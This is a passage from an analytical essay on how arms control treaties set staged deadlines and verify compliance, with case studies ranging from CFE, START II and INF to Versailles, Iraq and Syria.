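The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder for either NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2022). Each bloc could have no more than 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

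Each stage was a percentage of the equipment a country had to destroy. In the treaty text that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, each country had to eliminate 25 per cent of its excess in each category within 16 months of entry into force, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of it within 40. Percentages suited this case because one side had far more to destroy. In July 1992, the eastern group was about 11,300 tanks over its ceiling and the western group about 5,000 over its own, so the first stage came to roughly 2,800 tanks in the east and 1,200 in the west. If both groups had destroyed equal numbers, the western countries would have finished while the eastern ones still had thousands of tanks left to destroy.

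The first stage was slow because, for the first 120 days, each country could destroy equipment at no more than two sites at a time while inspectors checked the baseline declarations. The limit then rose to twenty. The first stage averaged about 1.6 per cent of the total per month and the last 3.3 per cent, so here too the heaviest work came at the end. By the end of March 1995, NATO countries had made 90 per cent of their cuts and the eastern countries 70 per cent.

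Both groups were below their ceilings when the 40 months ended on 17 November 1995. The eastern group's holdings had fallen from 110,581 items to 73,619, against a ceiling of 78,800. The western group's had fallen from 84,566 to 57,194, far below its ceiling of 75,912. According to a history of the treaty's inspections, also hosted by the federation, more than 58,000 weapons had been eliminated and over 2,500 inspections carried out by May 1996.

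Russia nevertheless missed the final date, because of where it kept its forces. The treaty had separate limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks, which protected countries such as Norway and Turkey from a build-up on their borders. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's share for two military districts was 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units, with 600 more tanks in storage. The article that set the flank limits began with the aim that no country's security should suffer "at any stage", but the limits applied only from month 40. Russia could therefore meet the targets for months 16 and 28 without moving any tanks off the flanks.

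The other governments knew in advance that the flank limits were a problem for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin asked four Western leaders in September 1993 to treat the limits as a serious problem, and Russian diplomats raised the issue again throughout 1994, according to the same history. Most NATO governments refused to change the treaty while its members were still carrying it out. In December 1994 Russia attacked rebel forces in Chechnya, on the southern flank, and within a month it had more than 40,000 troops and police there. By spring its forces were far over the limits.

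President Bill Clinton insisted in May 1995 that Russia meet the November deadline. By September the allies were offering to loosen the terms, which some Western analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*) would set a dangerous precedent. Russia rejected the offer, and on the day of the deadline the thirty members jointly declared that Russia was not in compliance.

They settled the matter in May 1996 by shrinking the area that counted as the flanks. The numerical limits stayed the same, according to the Acronym Institute. Russia also got three more years, until 31 May 1999, to reduce its forces in the original area. It had 1,897 tanks there and had to cut 97, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996). It could therefore keep 1,800, compared with an original limit of 1,300 including storage.

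The last-stage problem only partly explains this dispute. The dispute did peak at the final date, when Russia had already received nearly all the cuts it could expect from NATO. But the limits had become unworkable for Russia because of a war and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had accepted them, and Russia had said so two years before the deadline. An earlier flank deadline would have forced the argument sooner, perhaps before the war made compromise harder.

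By comparison, a second Russian promise had a deadline but no stages. In 1990, before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. This was legal but alarmed the other governments, so in June 1991 Moscow pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of those weapons by the end of 1995. According to the federation's history, there was little activity in 1992–93 and progress was slow afterwards. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general announced that his country could not meet it because of the cost, and asked for three more years. In 1996 the members accepted a new deadline of 2000.

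Over the same years, the same country therefore destroyed its equipment on schedule under the staged obligation and fell far behind under the unstaged one. The stages don't fully explain the difference, because inspectors had a right to watch the destruction west of the Urals but not east of them, and a poor government had good reason to spend its money first where others were checking.

### The Moscow Treaty: one date and no stages

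On 24 May 2002, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. Each country was to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. The treaty set no interim targets and no rules for counting warheads, and it did not require either side to destroy any.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) reports that Russia had wanted a treaty closer to START I, with similar counting rules and cuts that neither side could reverse. The Bush administration had already announced its reductions in November 2001 and at first wanted no treaty. It also wanted to be able to put warheads back if conditions changed. Under START's rules, the missiles and bombers it planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. Russia eventually accepted the American terms in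 exchange for a legally binding document.

In a letter to the Senate about the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Bush wrote that the United States and Russia no longer needed to "narrowly regulate every step". Several senators did not oppose ratification but questioned the lack of a schedule, verification and any requirement to destroy warheads. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, testified that the treaty "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want", since it did not limit those in storage. The association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* adds that Russia never said publicly which of its warheads it considered covered.

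The inequality helps to explain why the two governments could do without stages. The United States had decided to make the cuts anyway, so it gained little or nothing by holding back, and when G is close to zero even a single large cut satisfies the inequality. The parties in Lockwood and Thomas's model need small steps because they can't reverse them, whereas a country with warheads in storage can punish cheating directly by putting them back on missiles. That option also made the cuts worth less to the other side, as Russia complained.

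The treaty also expired on the day its limit fell due. A party that missed the date would no longer have been bound by the treaty the next day, so V at that moment was close to zero. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* records that the United States was down to 2,200 deployed warheads by February 2009, more than three years early. Experts put Russia at close to 2,600 in January 2010, though Moscow had declared no figure. New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011, before the deadline.

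## When the dates begin to bind, and how linked obligations delay them

START I's three deadlines were counted from its entry into force, more than three years after the two presidents signed it. If the treaty had taken effect six months after signature, the last ceiling would have applied from early 1999 instead of December 2001. The delay did little harm, since both governments still wanted the cuts. Other treaties have taken longer to enter into force, and some never did.

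Linked obligations, which one side owes only after the other has taken its own steps, also cause delay. Governments accept them because nobody wants to go first, but when one side is late, the other side's work stops too.

### START II

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (START II)* (1993) set two deadlines. Each side was to reach a ceiling of 4,250 warheads within seven years of START I's entry into force and complete the second stage by 1 January 2003. START I took effect late, which moved the first deadline to 5 December 2001 and left less than thirteen months for the second stage, including the removal of the last land-based multiple-warhead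 missiles.

Neither date was binding until the two governments exchanged ratification documents. Only one clause applied from signing, a ban on giving the heaviest missiles to any other country.

START II stalled first in Moscow. Yeltsin did not send it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, until June 1995, and the US Senate approved it the following January by 87 votes to 4 (Arms Control Association, *Brief Chronology of START II*). Many Russian politicians thought the terms unfair. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, explains that Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on multiple-warhead land missiles than the United States did. To stay level with the United States, Russia would have had to destroy those missiles and then build many expensive new ones with single warheads.

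In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed a protocol to START II that moved the deadline for the treaty's first stage to the end of 2004 and for the second to 31 December 2007. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign START II Accords; Yeltsin Pushes for Treaty*, this preserved the original ten years for the work, now running from 1997 to 2007. But the protocol also needed ratification, so the U.S. Senate, which had already approved the treaty, would have to vote again.

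The foreign ministers tried to recover some of the lost time by exchanging letters. By the end of 2003, four years before the destruction deadline, both countries would remove the warheads from the missiles they had to destroy. This promise too would begin only when START II took effect. Russia added that it expected a further treaty, START III, to be in force well before the 2003 date, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Protocol and Letters on Early Deactivation* (1997). The United States, however, would not open negotiations on START III until Russia had ratified START II, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Start II Ratification*.

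The Duma postponed its vote in December 1998, after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and again in April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Neither war concerned warhead numbers, but delaying the vote let members of parliament protest.

Russia finally ratified START II in May 2000. Bleek (2000), in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*, reported that Russia would not exchange ratification documents until the US Senate had approved the whole 1997 package. The package included agreements about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side's defences against long-range missiles. The Clinton administration had said it would submit the package once Russia ratified, but never did. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had indicated that the ABM agreements would fail.

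President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day, six and a half months before the original final date. The Russian foreign ministry blamed the American refusal to ratify, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). An American official told the Arms Control Association's journal that Russia's conditions had "made it impossible for START II to enter into force". Both accounts are partly right, since Russia delayed the treaty for its first seven years and the United States for the last two. Boese adds that Russian politicians who disliked START II came to see it as leverage to save the ABM Treaty, which gave them a reason to make its entry into force conditional.

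The main loss was the ban on multiple-warhead missiles. The Moscow Treaty, signed three weeks earlier, set a lower warhead ceiling but had no such ban, so Russia was free to keep its old multiple-warhead missiles in service for longer.

### The test ban

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in time for the 1996 target. Its ban takes legal effect all at once, 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified the treaty (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, these states are the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors.

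A rule like this is hard to satisfy even when most states are willing. If each of the 44 had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁴). In practice the chances aren't independent, because governments wait for their rivals to ratify.

*Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that by November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified and then revoked its ratification in 2023, to match the American position.

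The number of required states that have ratified the treaty has therefore fallen by one since April 2012, while total ratifications have risen by 22. The U.S. State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) listed 157 ratifications at that time, 36 of them from the 44 required states. The latest state to ratify, Tonga in July 2026, is not one of the 44.

Governments have kept to much of the ban anyway. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer than a dozen took place in the past thirty years. The treaty is probably not the only reason, because the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. Part of the verification system is also running. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, told Chernenko that more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337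 monitoring stations and laboratories was ready. Russia finished its own 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification.

However, the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. An inspection could help settle such a charge, but no state can yet demand one under the treaty.

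### North Korea, 1994: reactors before inspections

Neither of the nuclear deals with North Korea depended on ratification. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and related plants, which could produce plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The agreement set "a target date of 2003" for the reactors ("The World and Japan" Database, 1994).

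Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would also receive fuel oil, 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. Each year of American delay in finishing the reactor would therefore require another 500,000 tons.

North Korea had to comply fully with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors would check its past nuclear work, only after builders had completed "a significant portion" of the reactor project but before the key nuclear parts arrived. The agency needed three to four years for this work, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. To be finished by 2003, the reactors would therefore have had to be well advanced by about 1999.

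By November 2002, most estimates put completion of the reactors well beyond 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Because the American side was late with the reactors, North Korea did not yet owe the inspections that Washington most wanted. American officials asked it to start cooperating with the International Atomic Energy Agency early. The agreement did not require this, but waiting would have delayed the reactors further.

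The freeze at the declared plants nevertheless lasted eight years. It ended after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme, another route to a bomb. The consortium that was building the reactors suspended the oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart its plants and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each step was a response to the one before, and the sequence took about three months.

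### North Korea, 2007: two short deadlines

In the next attempt, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the original two governments. Their plan of 13 February 2007 was a political commitment and not a treaty, as the American Society of International Law's *Six-Party Talks Produce Action Plan on North Korean Nuclear Disarmament* explains, so its deadlines ran from that day. Within 60 days, North Korea was to shut down and seal its plants at Yongbyon and let inspectors return, and the others were to begin shipping the first 50,000 tons of fuel oil. In October the six governments added a second phase, due by 31 December.

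| Step | Owed by | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down and seal Yongbyon | North Korea | 14 April 2007 | July 2007 |
| Begin first 50,000 tons of oil | Other parties | 14 April 2007 | July 2007 |
| Disable three plants | North Korea | 31 December 2007 | Most steps done, then stopped |
| Declare all nuclear programmes | North Korea | 31 December 2007 | June 2008 |
| End terrorism listing | United States | No date | October 2008 |
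| Up to one million tons of oil in all | Other parties | No date | Not completed |

The first deadline slipped because North Korea would not close the reactor until it recovered about $25 million frozen in Macau. Authorities there had frozen the money after the US Treasury accused a Macau bank of laundering North Korean funds. Few banks were willing to handle the transfer, and it did not go through until June. North Korea shut the reactor down in July, and the oil arrived at about the same time.

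In the second phase, the joint text and the U.S. State Department described the link between the two sides' steps differently. The joint text, as quoted in the National Committee on North Korea's *Six Party Talks, October 2007* (2007), had the United States act "in parallel with the DPRK's actions", so both sides would move together. The State Department said in its own statement that removing North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism "will depend on" the declaration and the disabling of the plants, which implies that North Korea would go first.

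In January 2008 North Korea said it was slowing the work because oil deliveries were behind. It handed over its declaration on 26 June, nearly six months late. The same day, President Bush told Congress that he would take North Korea off the list, which he could do after 45 days.

The 45 days passed in August and North Korea stayed on the list. American officials now wanted to agree first on how inspectors would check the declaration, including their right to take samples. The October plan had set no method for checking it and no date for agreeing on one. North Korea replied that it had met its obligations. It stopped disabling the plants and in September barred inspectors from the plutonium separation plant. The United States removed North Korea from the list on 11 October, after an American envoy returned with what Washington described as an understanding on verification, and the disabling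 work resumed.

When the six governments met in Beijing in December to put that understanding in writing, North Korea refused to commit to sampling. The talks ended without agreement, and Washington said oil shipments would stop. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a nuclear weapon the following month.

Verification caused trouble in both deals because the negotiators left it until late or gave it no date, and the United States then asked for it earlier than the text required. North Korea had some reason to say that the terms had changed, and American officials had some reason to say that they could not reward a declaration they had no means of checking. If the deals had required agreement on inspection methods by a date before the declaration was due, the dispute would have come when both sides had more left to withhold, though North Korea might still have refused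 sampling.

### What the remedies cost

Negotiators can set the deadline as a calendar date, so that slow ratification does not push it back. The Moscow Treaty set its deadline at 31 December 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty took effect in June 2003, which still left nine and a half years to make the cuts.

When a treaty sets calendar dates, slow ratification uses up the time for the work. If START II had taken effect in May 2000 with its original dates, Russia would have had less than three years to do work planned for ten. A calendar date can also reward the party that delays, which can argue that the date has become impossible and ask for a later one. Counting from entry into force avoids this loss of time, and it works well if ratification is quick. New START's limits fell due seven years after it took effect, and both countries met them.

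Under provisional application, governments carry out some or all of a treaty once they sign it, before their parliaments approve it. START II's ban on transferring heavy missiles was a small example, and it probably didn't stop either side from doing anything it wanted to do. Larger steps are riskier. A government that destroys missiles provisionally cannot get them back if the other side's parliament rejects the treaty, and its own parliament may resent having the decision made for it. The method suits steps that governments can reverse or that are useful even if the treaty is never approved, such as exchanging data or building monitoring stations.

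The third remedy is to let a treaty start with few members and count each state's deadline from the date it joins. The nuclear ban treaty took effect in January 2021 after fifty ratifications, and no single government could block it. But its ten-year limit runs separately for each nuclear-armed state, so rivals that joined at different times would have different deadlines. If the United States joined in 2030 and Russia in 2035, the United States would have to finish disarming by 2040, while Russia could keep some of its weapons until 2045. Few governments would accept that, so separate deadlines work best for states that are not relying on each other's cuts.

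The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two methods. Each state's deadline for starting destruction depends on when it joined, but all states share one deadline for finishing. A state that joined in 2004 would have had two years from joining to start and only about three to finish.

Some treaties instead require ratification by a few key states and a set number of others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty others. It took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

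## How each stage is verified

The North Korean deals ran into trouble partly because their negotiators left inspection until late. Inspectors can fairly easily watch a government destroy the weapons it has declared, but finding hidden weapons is much harder because nobody can search a whole country. Governments that agree to a timetable therefore have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept at each date.

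### How early is early enough

The usual standard is timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough for others to respond before breakout is complete. Breakout time is how long a party that stops complying needs to gain a decisive advantage. The rule is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a country could secretly rebuild a missile force in 24 months. If inspectors visit each site once a year and need two months to analyse what they find, they may take up to 14 months to discover the work. If the country's rival then needs eight months to deploy missiles, the total is 22 months and the rule holds. But if the rival's parliament first debates for six months before approving the money, the total is 28 months and the rule fails, even though the inspections are unchanged.

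Negotiators can detect violations sooner with more frequent inspections, or prepare the response in advance. They can also lengthen breakout time, for example by having the parties destroy factories as well as weapons. Breakout time can shrink even while everyone complies, as it does in Gan's model of an AI pause.

Paul Nitze, who led the American team when talks on medium-range missiles began in 1981, described the same standard in a December 1987 speech. He said verification was meant to detect significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". The speech is part of a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile somewhere on its territory, but he thought the treaty he was defending met the standard anyway.

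### The INF Treaty, step by step

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy the missiles. They destroyed all 2,692 on time.

Verification began with baseline data that the two governments exchanged when they signed. The treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* required them to update the data within 30 days of entry into force and every six months afterwards. The first exchange listed 1,752 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. The update listed 1,846 and 846. Most of the Soviet increase came from 80 cruise missiles that the first total had left out, of a type the country had tested but never deployed.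 The data also covered launchers, support vehicles and the coordinates of each base.

Some American officials doubted the Soviet figures, which included 650 SS-20s, the three-warhead mobile missiles that had prompted the talks. In February 1988 the New York City Tribune reported a Pentagon dispute over whether the treaty would let the Soviet Union keep a hidden force. The report, which is also in the CIA file, cited sources who said that Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the number of SS-20s.

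Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, teams of ten inspectors then checked the declarations by visiting the declared sites and counting what was there. American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in 114 inspections, according to FAS. Such counts can reveal a false figure for a declared base, but not a base missing from the list.

Destruction came next, and neither side could destroy anything without the other's inspectors present. A government gave 30 days' notice of each round, and the inspectors announced their arrival 72 hours ahead and stayed until the work was finished. Soviet crews blew up SS-20s at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, while the Americans burned out rocket motors on the ground and cut up cruise missiles in Arizona. During the first six months each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s this way. *On-Site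 Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes these procedures in detail.

The three-year period had several interim dates:

| Due | What each side owed | Soviet progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (end of November 1988) | Destroy missiles it had tested but never deployed | All 80 destroyed in the first treaty year |
| 18 months (30 November 1989) | Destroy all missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km | Finished on 27 October 1989 |
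| 29 months (November 1990) | Keep no more than 200 warheads' worth of longer-range missiles | 454 of 654 SS-20s destroyed by about June 1990 |
| 3 years (end of May 1991) | Destroy everything else | Last SS-20 on 12 May 1991, last launchers on 28 May |

The 29-month limit dealt with an imbalance, since each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile carried one. If the sides had kept equal numbers of missiles towards the end, the Soviet Union would have had three times as many warheads. The limit of 200 warheads allowed it only 66 SS-20s. It still had 200 of the missiles after two years, so it had to destroy at least 134 in the next five months. Both sides therefore entered the last stage with small forces of about equal strength, which limited what either could gain by stopping there.

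Once a base's missiles and special structures were gone, its owner declared it closed. The other side then had 60 days to visit and confirm this. The United States had made 133 close-out inspections by August 1991, according to figures hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS's *Routine Closeout Inspections* explains that the closures let each government judge, between deadlines, whether the other was keeping pace.

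Inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was eliminated. Each side could make short-notice visits to the other's bases and former bases, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 visits over 13 years. If inspectors spread 20 visits at random over 130 sites, they would have about a 15 per cent chance of visiting any given site that year. They had no right to visit undeclared sites, where a government would be more likely to hide missiles.

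In the most unusual check, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for 13 years. The Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The Americans watched Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where workers had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so a banned SS-20 could have left the plant looking like an SS-25. At missile bases, where the same disguise was possible, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister, because the SS-20, with three warheads, emitted a different pattern from the SS-25, with one.

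The treaty's most serious dispute also arose at the Votkinsk gate. The Americans had installed a machine for X-raying railway wagons, and in early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety rules and the way its tapes were stored. In March they sent three missile wagons out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. James Baker, the secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. A joint team then spent five days at the plant, and by the end of March the machine was in use.

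### Why the dates held and the treaty did not

The INF Treaty suited a timetable better than most agreements. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, and a crew can destroy one in hours or days. The Soviet Union destroyed 600 of its 718 shorter-range SS-12 missiles in the first year. By contrast, the United States and Russia needed decades to destroy their chemical weapons, which have to be burned or neutralised in special plants.

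The ban was also total, so after the last date, anyone who saw a single SS-20 had proof of a violation. If the treaty had allowed each side 500 missiles, an inspector would have had to count them all to establish a violation. For this reason, Nitze expected START to need more kinds of inspection than the INF Treaty. He also argued that hidden missiles would lose their value under a total ban, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. If he was right, the ban lengthened breakout time, which made up for some of the gaps in inspection. Lamberth and Scharre agree that simple, complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules with exceptions, and add that agreements between two parties are easier to reach than agreements among many.

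Good design was only part of the reason verification worked. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States did, at a time when Gorbachev wanted better relations and less military spending. A less willing government could have used the X-ray dispute to stop the process. The inspections also required staff and money, which an early American estimate put at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

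Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after the United States had carried out 851 and Russia 540, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The treaty's ban had no end date, and from then on each side relied on its own satellites and spies to verify it.

The United States had complained of Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty since at least 2013, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. It accused Russia of developing and fielding a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

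Longer inspections might not have saved the INF Treaty. They covered sites that both sides had declared in 1988 and the gates of one Russian plant, but a different Russian manufacturer made the disputed missile. American intelligence did detect the violation, but the response was slow. Six years passed between the first complaints and the U.S. withdrawal, and nothing the United States tried in that time got Russia to comply.

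### What inspectors can give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, suggest that most countries arm without agreed limits partly because inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things such as how a base is defended or which officers are unhappy, and a rival can use that knowledge in a war or a coup. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the lack of limits, because a government that is keeping its promises could prove it by letting its rival look anywhere.

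Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Their condition for deterring a cheat, slightly simplified, is

[p + d(1 − p)] × L ≥ pW − c

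Here p is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect the programme in that period. L is the most the cheat can lose if the agreement collapses, W is what having the weapon is worth compared with being caught, and c is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected punishment. The programme is discovered either when the weapon appears or when monitors detect it earlier.

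Suppose L is 20, W is 50 and c is 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need to detect it about 11 per cent of the time. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, the required detection rate almost triples, to about 31 per cent. A government will refuse inspections good enough to reach 31 per cent if they would also show an enemy how to overthrow it.

The size of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and where it is. Factories that make plutonium or enriched uranium are few and large, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that a country could do at almost any military base, so verifying a ban on that work would open far more of its military to foreign inspectors.

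Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the years between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Limits on other forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would reveal how weak its own forces were.

The United States made a similar calculation about the INF Treaty. Nitze said that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, offered any hope of finding every hidden missile. Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. The gate monitors were a compromise. They could see what left the plant but not what went on inside. At Votkinsk the 30 Americans lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave. An American nurse who worked there wrote in 1992 that Soviet, and later Russian, officials often refused.

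A government that is cheating can also cite security as its reason for keeping inspectors out, which makes the theory hard to test from outside. The theory also doesn't explain why the trade-off looked mild enough in 1987 but not a few years earlier. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader, can lead rivals to risk intensive inspections. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 seems to be such a case.

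### Germany after 1919

When victors impose a timetable, the inspected country has reason to resist, both because it usually gets nothing in exchange except the end of its punishment and because the inspectors come from countries it regards as enemies.

The Treaty of Versailles of June 1919 required Germany to cut its army to 200,000 men within three months of the treaty taking effect, and to 100,000 by 31 March 1920. But the treaty did not take effect until 10 January 1920, which would have put the interim deadline in April, after the final one. The Allies moved the final deadline to 10 July. That month, at a conference in Spa, the German government said it needed a larger army to keep order, and the Allies gave it until 1 January 1921. Germany reached 100,000 at about that time, nine months after the original deadline.

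The Allies sent several hundred officers, organized as the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, to verify Germany's disarmament. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. German liaison officers went with them on visits, which often gave local units time to move things. Some officials refused to hand over records, and crowds sometimes attacked the inspectors. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923, inspections almost stopped until 1924.

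In early 1925 the Allies told Germany that it was still in breach, and they delayed the return of Cologne, which was due that January. But by then Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany. They withdrew the commission in January 1927 although it had not settled every question.

The commission also had no authority outside Germany. From 1925 the German army trained pilots at a secret base in Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and it later trained tank crews elsewhere in the country. In 1935 Germany openly rejected the limits. Better inspections alone would not have solved the problem, because Allied governments had known about many of the earlier violations but did not agree on how to respond.

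### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. United Nations officials had 45 days to plan the work, and once the Council approved the International Atomic Energy Agency's plan, the agency had another 45 days to carry it out. This timetable relied on Iraq's declaration being honest. A ban on Iraqi oil sales would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

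In its 1991 declaration under UN Security Council Resolution 687, Iraq admitted to chemical weapons and some missiles but falsely denied having a nuclear weapons programme or biological weapons. In June, inspectors found trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site, and Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive the inspectors off. The inspectors eventually destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons that summer. It later admitted this but could not prove how much it had destroyed. Had inspectors watched the destruction, as the resolution required, they would not have had to spend years trying to account for weapons that no longer existed.

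Iraq continued to conceal most of its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman stress that the discovery depended heavily on chance. American analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until late 2002. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the United States and its allies found no stockpiles after they invaded in March 2003.

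Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to listen in on Iraqi security communications, which suggests the fear had some basis. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had also not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. This explanation fits the years after 1996 better than the early ones, when Iraq did have weapons to hide.

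### Syria from 2013 to 2026

Rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. With the United States threatening air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 27 September the OPCW and the Security Council set a timetable far shorter than the convention's usual ten years. Syria was to make its production equipment unusable by 1 November. A later OPCW decision required it to ship its most dangerous chemicals abroad by 31 December and the rest by 5 February 2014. All of them were to be destroyed by 30 June.

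Syria met the November deadline a day early. The first shipment of chemicals left in January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing all the most dangerous ones, and the last left on 23 June. These delays were short for a country at war. Syria blamed the fighting for them, while American officials accused it of stalling. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous of the roughly 1,300 tonnes by August, and commercial plants finished the rest by January 2016.

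Syria's chemical weapons declaration was a bigger problem than the timetable. According to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), the OPCW had been unable to confirm the declaration since 2014. Syrian government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

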